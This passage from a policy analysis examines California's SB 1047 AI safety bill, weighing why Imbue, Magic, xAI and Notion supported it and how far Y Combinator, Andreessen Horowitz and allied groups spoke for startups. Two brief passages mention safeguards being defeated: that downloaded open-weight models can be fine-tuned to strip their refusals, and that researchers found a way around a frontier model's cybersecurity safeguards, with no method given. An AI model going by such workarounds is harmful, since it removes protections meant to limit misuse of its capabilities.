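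Magic had more to lose than Imbue or xAI because it was close enough to the threshold for the bill to matter and small enough for the duties to be a burden. A clear public letter from Magic would have been the best evidence from the three companies, but only its name in a press release survives.

The calculation for Imbue is different under the version of the bill it first supported, because that version's performance test could also cover cheap models. Imbue was trying to get strong results from less computing, which this test could penalise. It reported that its 70-billion-parameter model came close to Meta's Llama 3 70B on a set of reasoning benchmarks after both had been fine-tuned, although Meta had used more than seven times as much training text.

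If Imbue had been able to match a 10^26 FLOP model with a seventh of the computing, it would have needed about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 17 times what it had already used, rather than the 120 times needed to reach 10^26. At 2024 prices it would have cost $20 million to $30 million, which the company could have afforded. The comparison probably overstates Imbue's efficiency, because its benchmarks were multiple-choice questions, and a model can match a larger one on those without matching it at everything else. Even so, the March draft put Imbue at more risk than its training figures alone suggest, and Imbue was on the support list while that draft was in force.

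Imbue's investors may have made it easier for the company to support the bill. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, led its large 2023 funding round, and Simon Last, a co-founder of Notion, also took part. A founder backed mainly by a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill would have had more reason to keep quiet.

### Did they expect to gain on their rivals?

Companies that already spend money on safety can benefit when the law makes their competitors do the same. Anthropic was fairly open about wanting common standards. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the company as wanting to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry", referring to its own heavy investment in safety. Imbue's claim to have combined safety with competitiveness would fit the same motive, since a company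 with good practices has less to change when the law requires them.

The cost test added in June could have given Imbue a more specific advantage if it trained a model later than its competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a coalition letter objecting to the test because computing prices fall quickly. The signatories argued that a company that trained an expensive model would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor that waited six months might face different treatment.

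If Imbue had increased its training compute fourfold every year, roughly the leading developers' rate, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP after about three and a half years, in 2027. If computing prices had fallen by 30% a year, that training run would have cost between $40 million and $60 million, and the June and August texts would have exempted it. Larger companies that had passed both the compute and cost thresholds earlier would have kept their obligations. So the bill might have applied to Imbue's biggest rivals but not to Imbue, even after Imbue had caught up with the models those rivals were training in 2024.

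This doesn't explain Imbue's support well, because the company was already on the list in April rather than first coming forward in the summer. In April the bill had no cost test, and its performance test threatened efficient newcomers. A company looking for an advantage over larger rivals should have opposed that draft, or at least asked for changes before supporting it. Most plausibly, Imbue's founders believed in the bill and also expected it to place little burden on them for several years. Their letter is therefore better evidence than support from a company that would never train a large model, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted the duties the following year.

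For Magic, the question can't be answered without knowing when it backed the bill. If it did so in August or September, the bill could still have applied to it, because Magic had enough money to spend $100 million on a model within a year or two. The safety policy suggests that Magic's leaders took the risks seriously before anyone required them to. It also means that the bill would have required less extra work from Magic than from a company with no policy.

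It is hard to see why Musk would have expected SB 1047 to give him an advantage over rivals such as OpenAI, which opposed it. The bill would have applied to xAI as well, and xAI had had less time than its older competitors to build a safety team. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI was personal too. He had co-founded the company, fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued it twice, as Hetzner recounts.

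In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up, so the letter is poor evidence of disinterested concern. By August 2024, however, xAI was about to train at the scale that SB 1047 covered, and a pause for its competitors was no longer a prospect. His support for the bill is therefore more convincing than his signature on the letter, even if dislike of OpenAI made him more willing to give it.

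### What became of them by 2026

Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 did not lead to steady support for state regulation. When Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025, KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so, so xAI had not backed the bill while legislators were negotiating the text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also named only Anthropic when it summarised support from frontier developers.

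xAI did continue to separate rules on catastrophic risk from other rules. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it rejected other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. At the end of that year it sued to block a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish information about their training data. AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a company could consistently support SB 1047 and oppose it. But the lawsuit shows how little can be inferred from one endorsement about a company's view of state AI laws in general.

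SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI, still a newcomer in 2024, now has the same obligations under California's SB 53 as the largest laboratories. It would have been in the law's heavier tier even without the acquisition, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and X alone earned well over $500 million a year.

Magic has said little publicly since its 2024 funding round. It had announced a model that could take in 100 million tokens of text or code at once, but by the end of 2025 it had not made one widely available. There is no good public estimate of how much computing it has used. It does not appear to have campaigned for any of the later bills. If Magic trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would probably put the company in the lighter tier.

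Imbue had expected to become a covered developer under SB 1047. But in 2025 it released Sculptor, a tool that lets programmers run several coding agents at once, and built it around Anthropic's Claude Code instead of a large model of its own. At least for its main product, Imbue is now a customer of a covered developer, and that product depends partly on how carefully Anthropic tests and secures its models. Imbue doesn't seem to have published a letter on SB 53 like the one it wrote for SB 1047.

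## Notion and the case for safety rules on the models that startups build on

Notion, a San Francisco company, sells software for notes, documents and project planning. Its AI features run on models that other companies trained, and already did when SB 1047 reached the Assembly floor. Imbue's main product also depended on another company's model by 2025. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on Notion, but co-founder Simon Last publicly argued for the bill twice in August 2024.

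On 8 August the Los Angeles Times printed an article by Last supporting the bill and one opposing it by Paul Lekas, head of public policy at SIIA, the software trade association. Eight days later Notion (2024) sent Governor Newsom and the leaders of both chambers a longer letter, which Last signed.

Last argued that companies building on AI models can't make those models safe themselves, and that a disaster involving any one model would hurt them all, so he thought they would benefit from a law that made model developers take precautions. He added that Notion expected no direct or indirect costs of its own, and that modest rules now would help prevent harsher ones later. Opponents disputed each of these points. Their best argument was that startups would lose access to models they needed if the bill made developers less willing to release them.

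### Who can make a model safe?

A company that pays to use a model can filter its inputs and outputs or switch to another model, but it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Simon Last called it an "unrealistic and crippling burden" to make application developers solely responsible for the safety of systems they didn't develop.

Application makers test the models they use. Notion says its specialists write evaluation criteria for each feature and check new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source communities before the company uses them. These tests measure how well a model does tasks such as summarising a meeting. Testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon takes different expertise, and a person who wanted that help would have little reason to seek it through a note-taking app.

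Opponents wanted the law to regulate how models are used rather than the models themselves. Engine (2024), a startup advocacy group, proposed rules for "problematic outputs or high-risk applications". The argument for this is that application makers know their customers, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it. This is persuasive for harms such as biased hiring tools, which SB 1047 did not address. On deliberate mass harm, Last replied that the acts were already crimes, and compared relying on those laws to dropping background checks for gun buyers because murder is illegal.

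Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this choice with a game-theory model. In it, a developer decides how much safety to build into a general-purpose AI model, then an application maker adapts it and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 of revenue, which the developer and the application maker split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rules, each company adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. If the law requires only the application maker to reach a total of 1.8, the developer does best by adding nothing and leaving the application maker to add all 1.8.

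| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.8, from the application maker only | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2, from the developer only | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |

In this example, a weak rule on the application maker makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule, and takes most of the application maker's profit. A rule on the developer improves safety and makes the application maker better off, much as Last claimed. But Laufer and his co-authors found that rules on both companies worked best, so their results don't support leaving application makers with no duties. They also assumed that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when the danger is a rare catastrophe that most customers never think about.

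### A disaster and everyone else's customers

Last expected that a critical harm caused by one AI product would damage consumer trust in all of them. If sales of AI software fell by 10% after such an event, Notion would lose money however careful it had been. The developer responsible would lose sales too, but it wouldn't pay for Notion's losses, so it has less reason to prevent such a harm than the industry as a whole does.

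This justifies the bill only if its requirements would have made a disaster less likely. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, doubted this. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that developers had no standard tests for critical harms. She also saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Lekas also cited the lack of accepted technical standards. If the tests don't work, they could give companies like Notion false confidence.

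Last accepted that the models of 2024 lacked these hazardous capabilities, but he saw warning signs and wanted developers to test the next generation. He also wrote that many responsible companies were already doing what the bill required. If so, the bill would have added little to those companies' costs or to their safety. Notion would have benefited mainly from the bill's effect on developers that did less, or that might otherwise have stopped testing once it became expensive.

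### Would developers stop releasing open-weight models?

Engine described three ways startups depend on model development. Some train their own models, some build on open-source ones, and others use existing models and benefit when the companies that make them compete on price and quality. Engine did not estimate the size of each group. Open models spare a startup the most expensive part of the work, so it pays only for fine-tuning and running the model.

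In May 2024 the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* warned that compliance costs might discourage developers from releasing open models, "depriving smaller companies of the models they need to build their businesses". IBM and Meta had launched the alliance, and Meta was the leading American supplier of large open-weight models. According to the statement, others had already derived more than 600 models from Llama 3, which Meta had released only weeks before. Meta also complained to Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the argument was also about Meta's own decision whether to release open models.

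Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, by a journalist with a computer science degree, explains the problem most clearly. Meta trained its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to remove those refusals. The July text of SB 1047 would have made Meta give "reasonable assurance" about modified copies as well as the original. Cautious lawyers might have concluded that the only safe course was to withhold the weights. The concern was about successors to Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model at the time, which had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

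The game-theory model can illustrate this too, because it allows the developer to walk away, leaving both companies with nothing. With the numbers used above, the developer would walk away if the law required more than about 2.7 units of safety. If it kept only a tenth of the revenue, as a company that gives its weights away might, it would walk away above about 1.1 units. A requirement that a company selling access would accept might therefore be enough to end an open release.

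Last wrote in his letter that the bill would not ban open-source models, but he did not really address the possibility that developers would stop releasing them. He wrote that a company unable to give any assurance about a model, open or closed, should not release it. That is defensible for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but it doesn't help a startup that loses access to a useful and probably harmless model because the developer's lawyers were cautious.

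The August amendments reduced this risk but did not remove it. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, says that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the person who caused the harm. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still applied the ban on releasing a risky model to risks from that model's derivatives.

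Its definition of a derivative was also oddly drafted. The only fine-tuned copies it mentioned were those that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, that left out a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars. But developers still had to test for the risks of later modifications, so a court might have read the definition differently, and a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not have counted on the loophole.

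In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but still expected the bill to harm the startups and small businesses that use open-source AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported AI regulation in general and had praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, so its objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest than Meta's.

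### Last's answers on shutdown, computing and "reasonable assurance"

Last's letter also answered three criticisms of the bill's wording. Some of the answers are stronger than others because Wiener was amending the text that same week.

Opponents said that open-source developers could not comply with the duty to be able to shut a model down, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Last replied that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and accused those who said otherwise of misleading their readers. The final text clearly supports his reading. But two weeks earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that the July text applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives and not to the original covered model. A summary of the bill by the European Audiovisual Observatory has the same gap. Wiener had been saying for weeks that the duty covered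 only the developer's own copies, so Last was right about the bill's intent, but the July wording gave the opponents a basis for their reading.

On the computing threshold, he argued that training compute strongly predicts what a model can do, and that President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same figure of 10^26. Engine thought any such number would go out of date. Regulators might raise it as models improved, or lower it to cover more companies once developers could build capable models with less compute. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) expected startups and universities to pass the threshold soon. Understanding AI raised the opposite concern, that developers might never need to spend $100 million on one model because they were getting better results from the same spending.

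Both problems are real, but the fixed $100 million minimum protected small companies from the one that worried Engine. The law would not have covered a startup with little money even if the computing threshold had fallen to 10^25. Last's argument that compute predicts capability doesn't show whether the threshold would have kept covering the dangerous models, but that was a problem more for the bill's supporters than for startups.

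The bill required developers to have "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lekas wrote that the bill would force developers to anticipate every possible misuse. Last answered that it covered only the critical harms it defined, and required reasonable assurance rather than proof. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected more narrowly that the bill never specified how much certainty was enough, only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

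Wiener had already agreed to drop the phrase when Last defended it. Amendments announced on 15 August, the day before the date on Last's letter, replaced it with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law which requires the precautions a sensible person would take. The change made the duty easier to interpret, though courts had never applied the standard to the release of an AI model. The amendments also narrowed the civil penalties and removed the penalty of perjury, to which Andreessen Horowitz had objected at length. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, called the amendments "window dressing", according to SC Media, which undersells them given these changes.

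### What could go wrong for a company that pays for access

Notion told Newsom that it was "not concerned about indirect effects" from rules on the companies it worked with. That was mostly reasonable for a company in its position. If a developer spent $20 million a year on compliance and sold $4 billion of access to its models, passing on the whole cost would raise prices by 0.5%. A startup that spent $200,000 a year on access would pay another $1,000.

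Competition might have mattered more to startups than compliance costs. Engine argued that liability attached to training itself would discourage new developers, and that certifying a model's safety before training would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". With fewer developers competing, the prices startups pay could rise by more than the developers' compliance costs. In a second letter, sent to the Assembly speaker and published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren argued that a law covering only a few large companies might let them influence the regulator and protect their own position.

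In August, Wiener moved the required tests from before training to before release, which addressed much of Engine's complaint about guesswork. The same amendments removed the uniform pricing rule. Calvin said both startups and larger companies had warned of the rule's unintended consequences. Notion's letter, written the day after the amendments, did not mention the rule's removal, though the rule might have helped companies like Notion.

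A startup could also lose access to the model it built on. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, but a company that rents out a model can already do that, with or without a law. Andreessen Horowitz raised a stronger objection, that the Attorney General could order a developer to shut down a model on which other businesses relied. The August amendments removed explicit references to shutdown and deletion as court remedies. A court could still have ordered a company to stop breaking the law, which in an extreme case might have meant withdrawing a model.

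Commercial decisions can change access just as suddenly. In July 2026 Anthropic planned to remove its Claude Fable 5 model from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It cited limited capacity, then delayed the change by a few days after complaints. No safety law was involved. The change mainly affected subscribers, since startups that use a model through an API generally pay by use already.

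Notion was not entirely neutral either. VentureBeat reported that it offered its customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both companies' own products, so duties on those companies would have fallen on businesses that were both its suppliers and its competitors. Nothing in the letter suggests that this was Last's motive, and the costs would have been small for companies of that size.

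### Open-weight models since January 2026

Open-weight models have remained easy to buy since SB 53 took effect. In mid-2026 the American cloud company DigitalOcean listed more than 70 models. They included OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, along with the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM.

Notion now uses open-weight models. In March 2026 it added MiniMax M2.5 to its customisable agents, and Notion's *Run Custom Agents for less with MiniMax M2.5* (2026) described the model as up to ten times more cost-efficient for basic tasks. Notion then added Kimi K2.6. According to Fla in *Kimi K2.6 model now available in Notion with open-weight support*, this was Notion's first open-weight model comparable to the leading systems. Both models come from Chinese companies. A shortage of open models would therefore hurt Notion more now than when Last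 wrote his letter.

The continued supply of open models counts against any prediction that state regulation of frontier models would end open releases. It is much weaker evidence about the effects SB 1047 would have had, because SB 53 left out the provisions that most worried open-weight developers. The California State Senate described SB 53 as putting into law commitments that the large developers had already made voluntarily.

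Many open models would have been too small for either law anyway. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, reported training the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion of its parameters active at a time. By the formula applied earlier to Imbue, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the 10^26 threshold. Later versions were trained further, but they would have needed more than 30 times the original compute to reach the threshold.

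A catalogue also can't show which models developers decided not to publish. A better test would be whether an American developer chose to release an open model above 10^26 FLOP under a law like SB 1047. No state has passed such a law, so nobody has run that test. Startups now have more suppliers to choose from, however. A startup that could not get Meta's next model in 2024 would have had few substitutes of similar quality, whereas in 2026 it could use a Chinese model if its customers would accept that.

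### Would modest rules prevent harsher ones?

The letter's last argument was that reasonable regulation would prevent the kind of incident that leads to "knee-jerk overregulation". Engine feared that the rules would grow instead, and compared the threshold to the federal income tax, which came to cover far more people than it first did. State laws have moved a little in that direction, since Illinois added its audits less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, though only for large frontier developers.

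In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, three days after the model's launch. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended the model worldwide from 12 June until 1 July. It argued that other leading models could find the same software flaws, and that no company could release a frontier model if every isolated workaround led to a withdrawal.

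Last was right that a safety failure at one developer can lead to government action that hurts everyone building on its model. But SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when the order came, and did not prevent it. SB 1047 might have done better, since it would have required more of developers before release, but its tests were aimed at critical harms and might well have missed a narrow workaround like this one. The episode also gives some support to the opponents, who had feared a sudden shutdown order, though this one came from Washington under export law.

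### A company with 100 million users

Notion was a startup only in a loose sense, though Last wrote in the Los Angeles Times as a startup founder. In his letter, he says it has over 100 million users in one place and tens of millions in another. By either figure, it was far larger than a company with two founders and no sales. Notion could negotiate with its suppliers, and it had staff to test a replacement if one of them withdrew a model. Switching is technically easy for a small company too, since DigitalOcean's customers can do it by changing an address and a model name in their code. But it is harder for a company without a team to check that the product still works afterwards.

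Price also matters more to a small company. At Fable 5's rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a product that took in a billion tokens a month and produced 200 million would cost $20,000 a month to run. A model at a tenth of the price would cost $2,000. Notion could absorb the difference or pass it on to customers, but for two founders without much funding it could decide whether they had a business. Those founders had much more reason than Notion to worry about whether Meta would publish its next model, though they had as much reason to fear a disaster.

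## Whether Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and their allies spoke for startups

Simon Last argued mainly from one company's position, while several opponents of SB 1047 claimed to speak for thousands of startups. The most prominent were Y Combinator (YC), which gives young companies money and training in return for shares, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The National Venture Capital Association and Engine made similar claims. None of the four appears to have polled founders before taking a position, so their claims depend on who signed their letters, whom they had invested in and how well they described the bill.

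### Little Tech

Garry Tan, YC's chief executive, popularised the phrase "little tech", and other venture capitalists then adopted it, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024). In *Why YC went to DC* (2024), Tan wrote that he had gone to Washington to "be the voice of little tech". He asked officials to favour open source AI, act against anticompetitive behaviour by the largest technology companies and ban agreements that stop employees from moving to a competitor.

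At YC, the phrase began mostly as a complaint about Big Tech. Luther Lowe, the lobbyist Tan had hired, had spent years at Yelp fighting Google over how it ranked restaurant reviews. He told Bloomberg that the largest companies had misrepresented startups in the past. But YC was on the same side as Google and Meta on SB 1047.

People who used the label also disagreed about politics. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, called Donald Trump the best presidential candidate for little tech, while Tan supported Kamala Harris. A month after the veto, a16z joined Microsoft in a public plea against AI regulation. The commentary *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences* (2024) dismissed a16z's claim to have been protecting small companies from SB 1047, because the bill would have affected them "only trivially". Both a16z and YC later backed the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that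 campaigned on subsequent state bills.

### Who wrote the letters and who could sign them

YC's letter became public on 21 June 2024. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reported that more than 140 AI startup founders had signed it. Lowe called it a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up" from YC's founders in less than 48 hours, and said it represented the voice of Little Tech in California.

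Bloomberg's account of the wider campaign sounds less spontaneous. Lowe went through YC's list of companies and asked those the bill might affect to tell the Assembly Judiciary Committee that they opposed it. Founders may well have been eager to do so, but Lowe asked only for opposition, so a YC founder who liked the bill had nothing to sign. Lowe worked for YC, which makes its money from its shares in startups, usually at least 7% of each company it funds.

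In late July, Lowe invited every AI founder living in Wiener's San Francisco district to an event at YC's offices. This was a fairer way to hear from founders, because they were invited regardless of their views, and Wiener came and answered criticism. More than 100 founders attended, and Bloomberg said they were there to "lambast" the bill. Lowe then circulated a memo in Sacramento saying that most of the attendees ran startups "directly impacted" by the bill, but that month's thresholds were so high that very few could have been.

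Tan wrote to Newsom on 26 September asking him to veto the bill, and Newsom did so three days later. Bloomberg reported that Newsom's explanation included many of the concerns founders had raised at the event. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill, said she had never seen the startup community join large technology companies in a fight like this. Legislators had some reason to take notice, since founders were more sympathetic opponents than Meta.

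Andreessen Horowitz mostly campaigned in its own name. *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), a podcast from 6 June, introduced the bill to the technology community. Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, explained it again in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*. Transformer reported that the firm also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. People who had never worked at a startup could also send it.

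The firm's open letter followed in the last week of June. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quotes its warning of a chilling effect on "small business entrepreneurship". Like other venture capital firms, a16z earns fees and a share of the profits from money it invests for others. It said it understood startups because it worked closely with founders and managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, but it did not claim that those founders had authorised its position.

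The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), whose members are investment firms that pay it dues, sent two letters signed by its president, Bobby Franklin. In August, it wrote on behalf of investors and the entrepreneurs they support, but did not mention consulting those entrepreneurs. In September, it requested a veto and claimed to represent "hundreds of venture capital (VC) firms and portfolio companies" (NVCA, 2024).

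The August letter was also out of date, so even if every NVCA member had approved it, they would have been responding partly to an earlier draft of the bill. It criticised a requirement to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, which came from that draft. Four days earlier, a16z had quoted the current text, which required developers to assess the risk of "critical harms". Franklin correctly pointed out that compliance is harder for small teams, but he did not mention the $100 million threshold, which exempted almost all of them.

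Engine had a looser connection with the companies it spoke for. Nathan Lindfors, its policy director, wrote that it worked with "a community of thousands" of startups, which doesn't mean that they were members or approved its letters. Engine is a nonprofit that has reportedly received funding from Google. Lindfors described the bill more carefully than the investors did. He acknowledged that the amendments had improved it, focused mainly on its indirect effects, and said that direct regulation of startups could happen "in the near future".

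The last of these documents, the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, had no named organiser, so it isn't clear who paid for it. Anyone could sign through an online form. By 16 September the list had 228 entries, at least four of which were repeats. About 80 gave the signer's title as founder or chief executive. Excluding funds and nonprofits, and counting each company once, these came from roughly 70 companies. The rest included professors, students, think tank staff, a retired person and more than a dozen investors, three of whom worked for a16z or its cryptocurrency arm.

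Parts of the letter closely match a16z's open letter from June. Both warn of a "downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion", and then of harm to small business entrepreneurship. Someone probably reused the firm's text, but that doesn't prove a16z ran the petition. Seven entries came from Black Forest Labs, an image-model company that a16z had invested in that summer. Twelve signers' personal messages consist only of "This is a message from" and the signer's name, which looks like the form's default text.

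### Wiener's accusations and Andreessen Horowitz's reply

On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused the two firms of misinforming startup founders. He added that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, though he had approached YC in 2023, before introducing it. In a reply signed on 2 August by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z (2024) disputed most of Wiener's legal claims but offered no replacement wording.

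Wiener and Ramaswamy disagreed mainly over whether the bill applied to startups. Wiener wrote that it covered "only large labs, not startups", because a model had to cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy answered that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" that figure, and pointed out that several of a16z's own companies had raised more than $100 million.

NVCA's figures make "routinely" very hard to defend. It counted $159 billion raised by more than 4,200 California AI startups since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. A few very large fundraisings pull that average up, so the typical startup raised less. The money also had to cover salaries, offices and other expenses, while the bill's $100 million threshold concerned the computing for a single model, so a startup could raise $100 million without coming close to the threshold.

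The bill would have covered almost no startups, but Wiener was wrong to suggest that it could cover none. It had no exemption for startups, and Magic, with 23 employees and about $465 million raised, could have crossed the threshold within a year or two.

Ramaswamy's better point was about fine-tuning. The July text covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever it cost. Wiener mentioned this rule in passing, but elsewhere in the same letter he wrote as if only models costing over $100 million were covered. If 10^26 FLOP cost $140 million to $210 million in 2024, fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost $42 million to $63 million. Most startups could not have come close to affording that, but it was well below the $100 million Wiener kept repeating, and it would have fallen as computing became cheaper. Wiener did not add the $10 million minimum for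 fine-tuning until August.

The firm then overstated its case. Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold and that the number covered would probably triple within a year. But he counted all the computing used to train models such as Llama 3.1, while the threshold applied only to computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 FLOP, so there was no covered base model to fine-tune.

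He also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill set no minimum for derivative models. This seems to misread who had to comply. A startup that made a small change to a covered model did not become its developer under the bill, and the original developer remained responsible for assessing the risks of modified copies. That responsibility could still hurt the startup if it led the developer not to publish the model.

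YC was wrong about criminal penalties. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes YC's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not count. NVCA more accurately warned of possible imprisonment for misrepresenting what a model could do.

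Ramaswamy accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. That is a reasonable worry about a badly designed certificate, and Wiener removed the penalty of perjury in August. But only the few companies with covered models would have had to sign a certificate. The 140 founders had endorsed a much more frightening claim, and there is no way to know how many would have signed without it.

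Wiener and Ramaswamy both gave incomplete accounts of civil liability. Wiener said that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever its size, while SB 1047 would let only the Attorney General sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users often prevent claims for purely financial losses. This is true, but it has little bearing on the harms the bill covers, because someone injured in an attack on a power station has usually signed no contract with the developer and has suffered more than a financial loss.

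Ramaswamy was right that the bill would create new duties and penalties for covered developers. Wiener also seems to have understated how far the July text's enforcement section went, since in August he limited the civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

YC had predicted that AI companies would leave California because companies elsewhere would escape the bill. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy objected that the text contained no such condition and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. In the same letter, he argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states, which is somewhat inconsistent with the claim that developers could avoid it by moving away. Wiener could have settled whether the bill covered developers outside California by writing the condition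 into it. The question made no practical difference to startups below the bill's thresholds, because the bill gave them no duties.

YC also claimed that courts might apply the bill to search engines, recommendation algorithms and even "pedestrian software". The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but a program also had to meet the computing and spending tests. Wiener was more sympathetic to YC's complaint that 10^26 FLOP might become a poor measure of risk. He noted that a state agency could change the number after 2027, and Ramaswamy replied that nothing would stop the agency from using this power to regulate more startups. That concern was reasonable for companies that fine-tuned models, because in July the bill had no spending minimum to protect them.

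The two sides also argued about who would gain from the bill. According to Tech Brew (2024), Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Wiener answered that Meta and Google would hardly oppose a bill that did this. Their opposition suggests that they had not designed the bill, but a law can favour large companies even if they don't want it. If compliance cost every covered developer $3 million a year, it would equal 2% of a $150 million training budget and 0.3% of a $1 billion one. Midha's phrase "regressive tax" was a fair description for a company like Magic, but thousands of startups would not be covered and would have no compliance costs.

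Later, a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* still claimed that the bill would have banned open source, that it passed "with nearly unanimous support" and that some versions would have applied to research labs and individual coders. The bill never banned open source models, and 25 legislators across the two chambers voted against it in the final votes. The claim about labs and coders has a basis in the March draft, which had no spending minimum.

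### About 3% of California's AI startups

NVCA's count of more than 4,200 startups gives a rough idea of how many companies each group could have represented.

| Group | Companies | Share of 4,200 |
|---|---|---|
| YC letter, if each signer came from a different company | About 140 | 3.3% |
| YC letter, if two founders signed for each company | About 70 | 1.7% |
| Founders and chief executives on the veto letter | About 70 | 1.7% |
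| AI developers in a16z's portfolio | Nearly 100 | 2.4% |
| Companies on the April support list, plus Notion, Magic and xAI | At most 21 | 0.5% |

The YC letter has two rows because some reporters counted founders and others counted companies. Gardiner and Korte wrote of more than 140 founders, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported over 140 companies. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported more than 130 founders. Startups often have two or three founders, so the number of companies could be much smaller than 140.

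The 4,200 figure is also rough. It covers startups that raised venture capital in California after 2020, some of which must have closed or been sold by the summer of 2024. It leaves out companies that never took venture capital, whose founders might have had different views and would have had less reason to listen to investors. It also depends on what counts as an AI startup, a label that became more attractive to founders as investors looked for it. Some companies in the table were not Californian, or not really AI startups.

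Tan counted 5,000 startups and 11,000 founders in YC's community, so 140 companies would be 2.8% of the startups, and 140 people would be 1.3% of the founders. But many of those startups were old, closed or unrelated to AI. YC expected to fund more than 500 companies in 2024, nearly all of them related to AI in some way. Compared with that single year's intake, 140 is a respectable number to gather in two days. It is evidence that opposition was common among founders close to YC, but not that most of them shared it.

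None of these groups was a random sample of founders. Roughly seven companies signed YC's letter for every company on the supporting side, if each signature represents one company. That ratio would match opinion among founders only if supporters and opponents were equally likely to see a letter and sign it.

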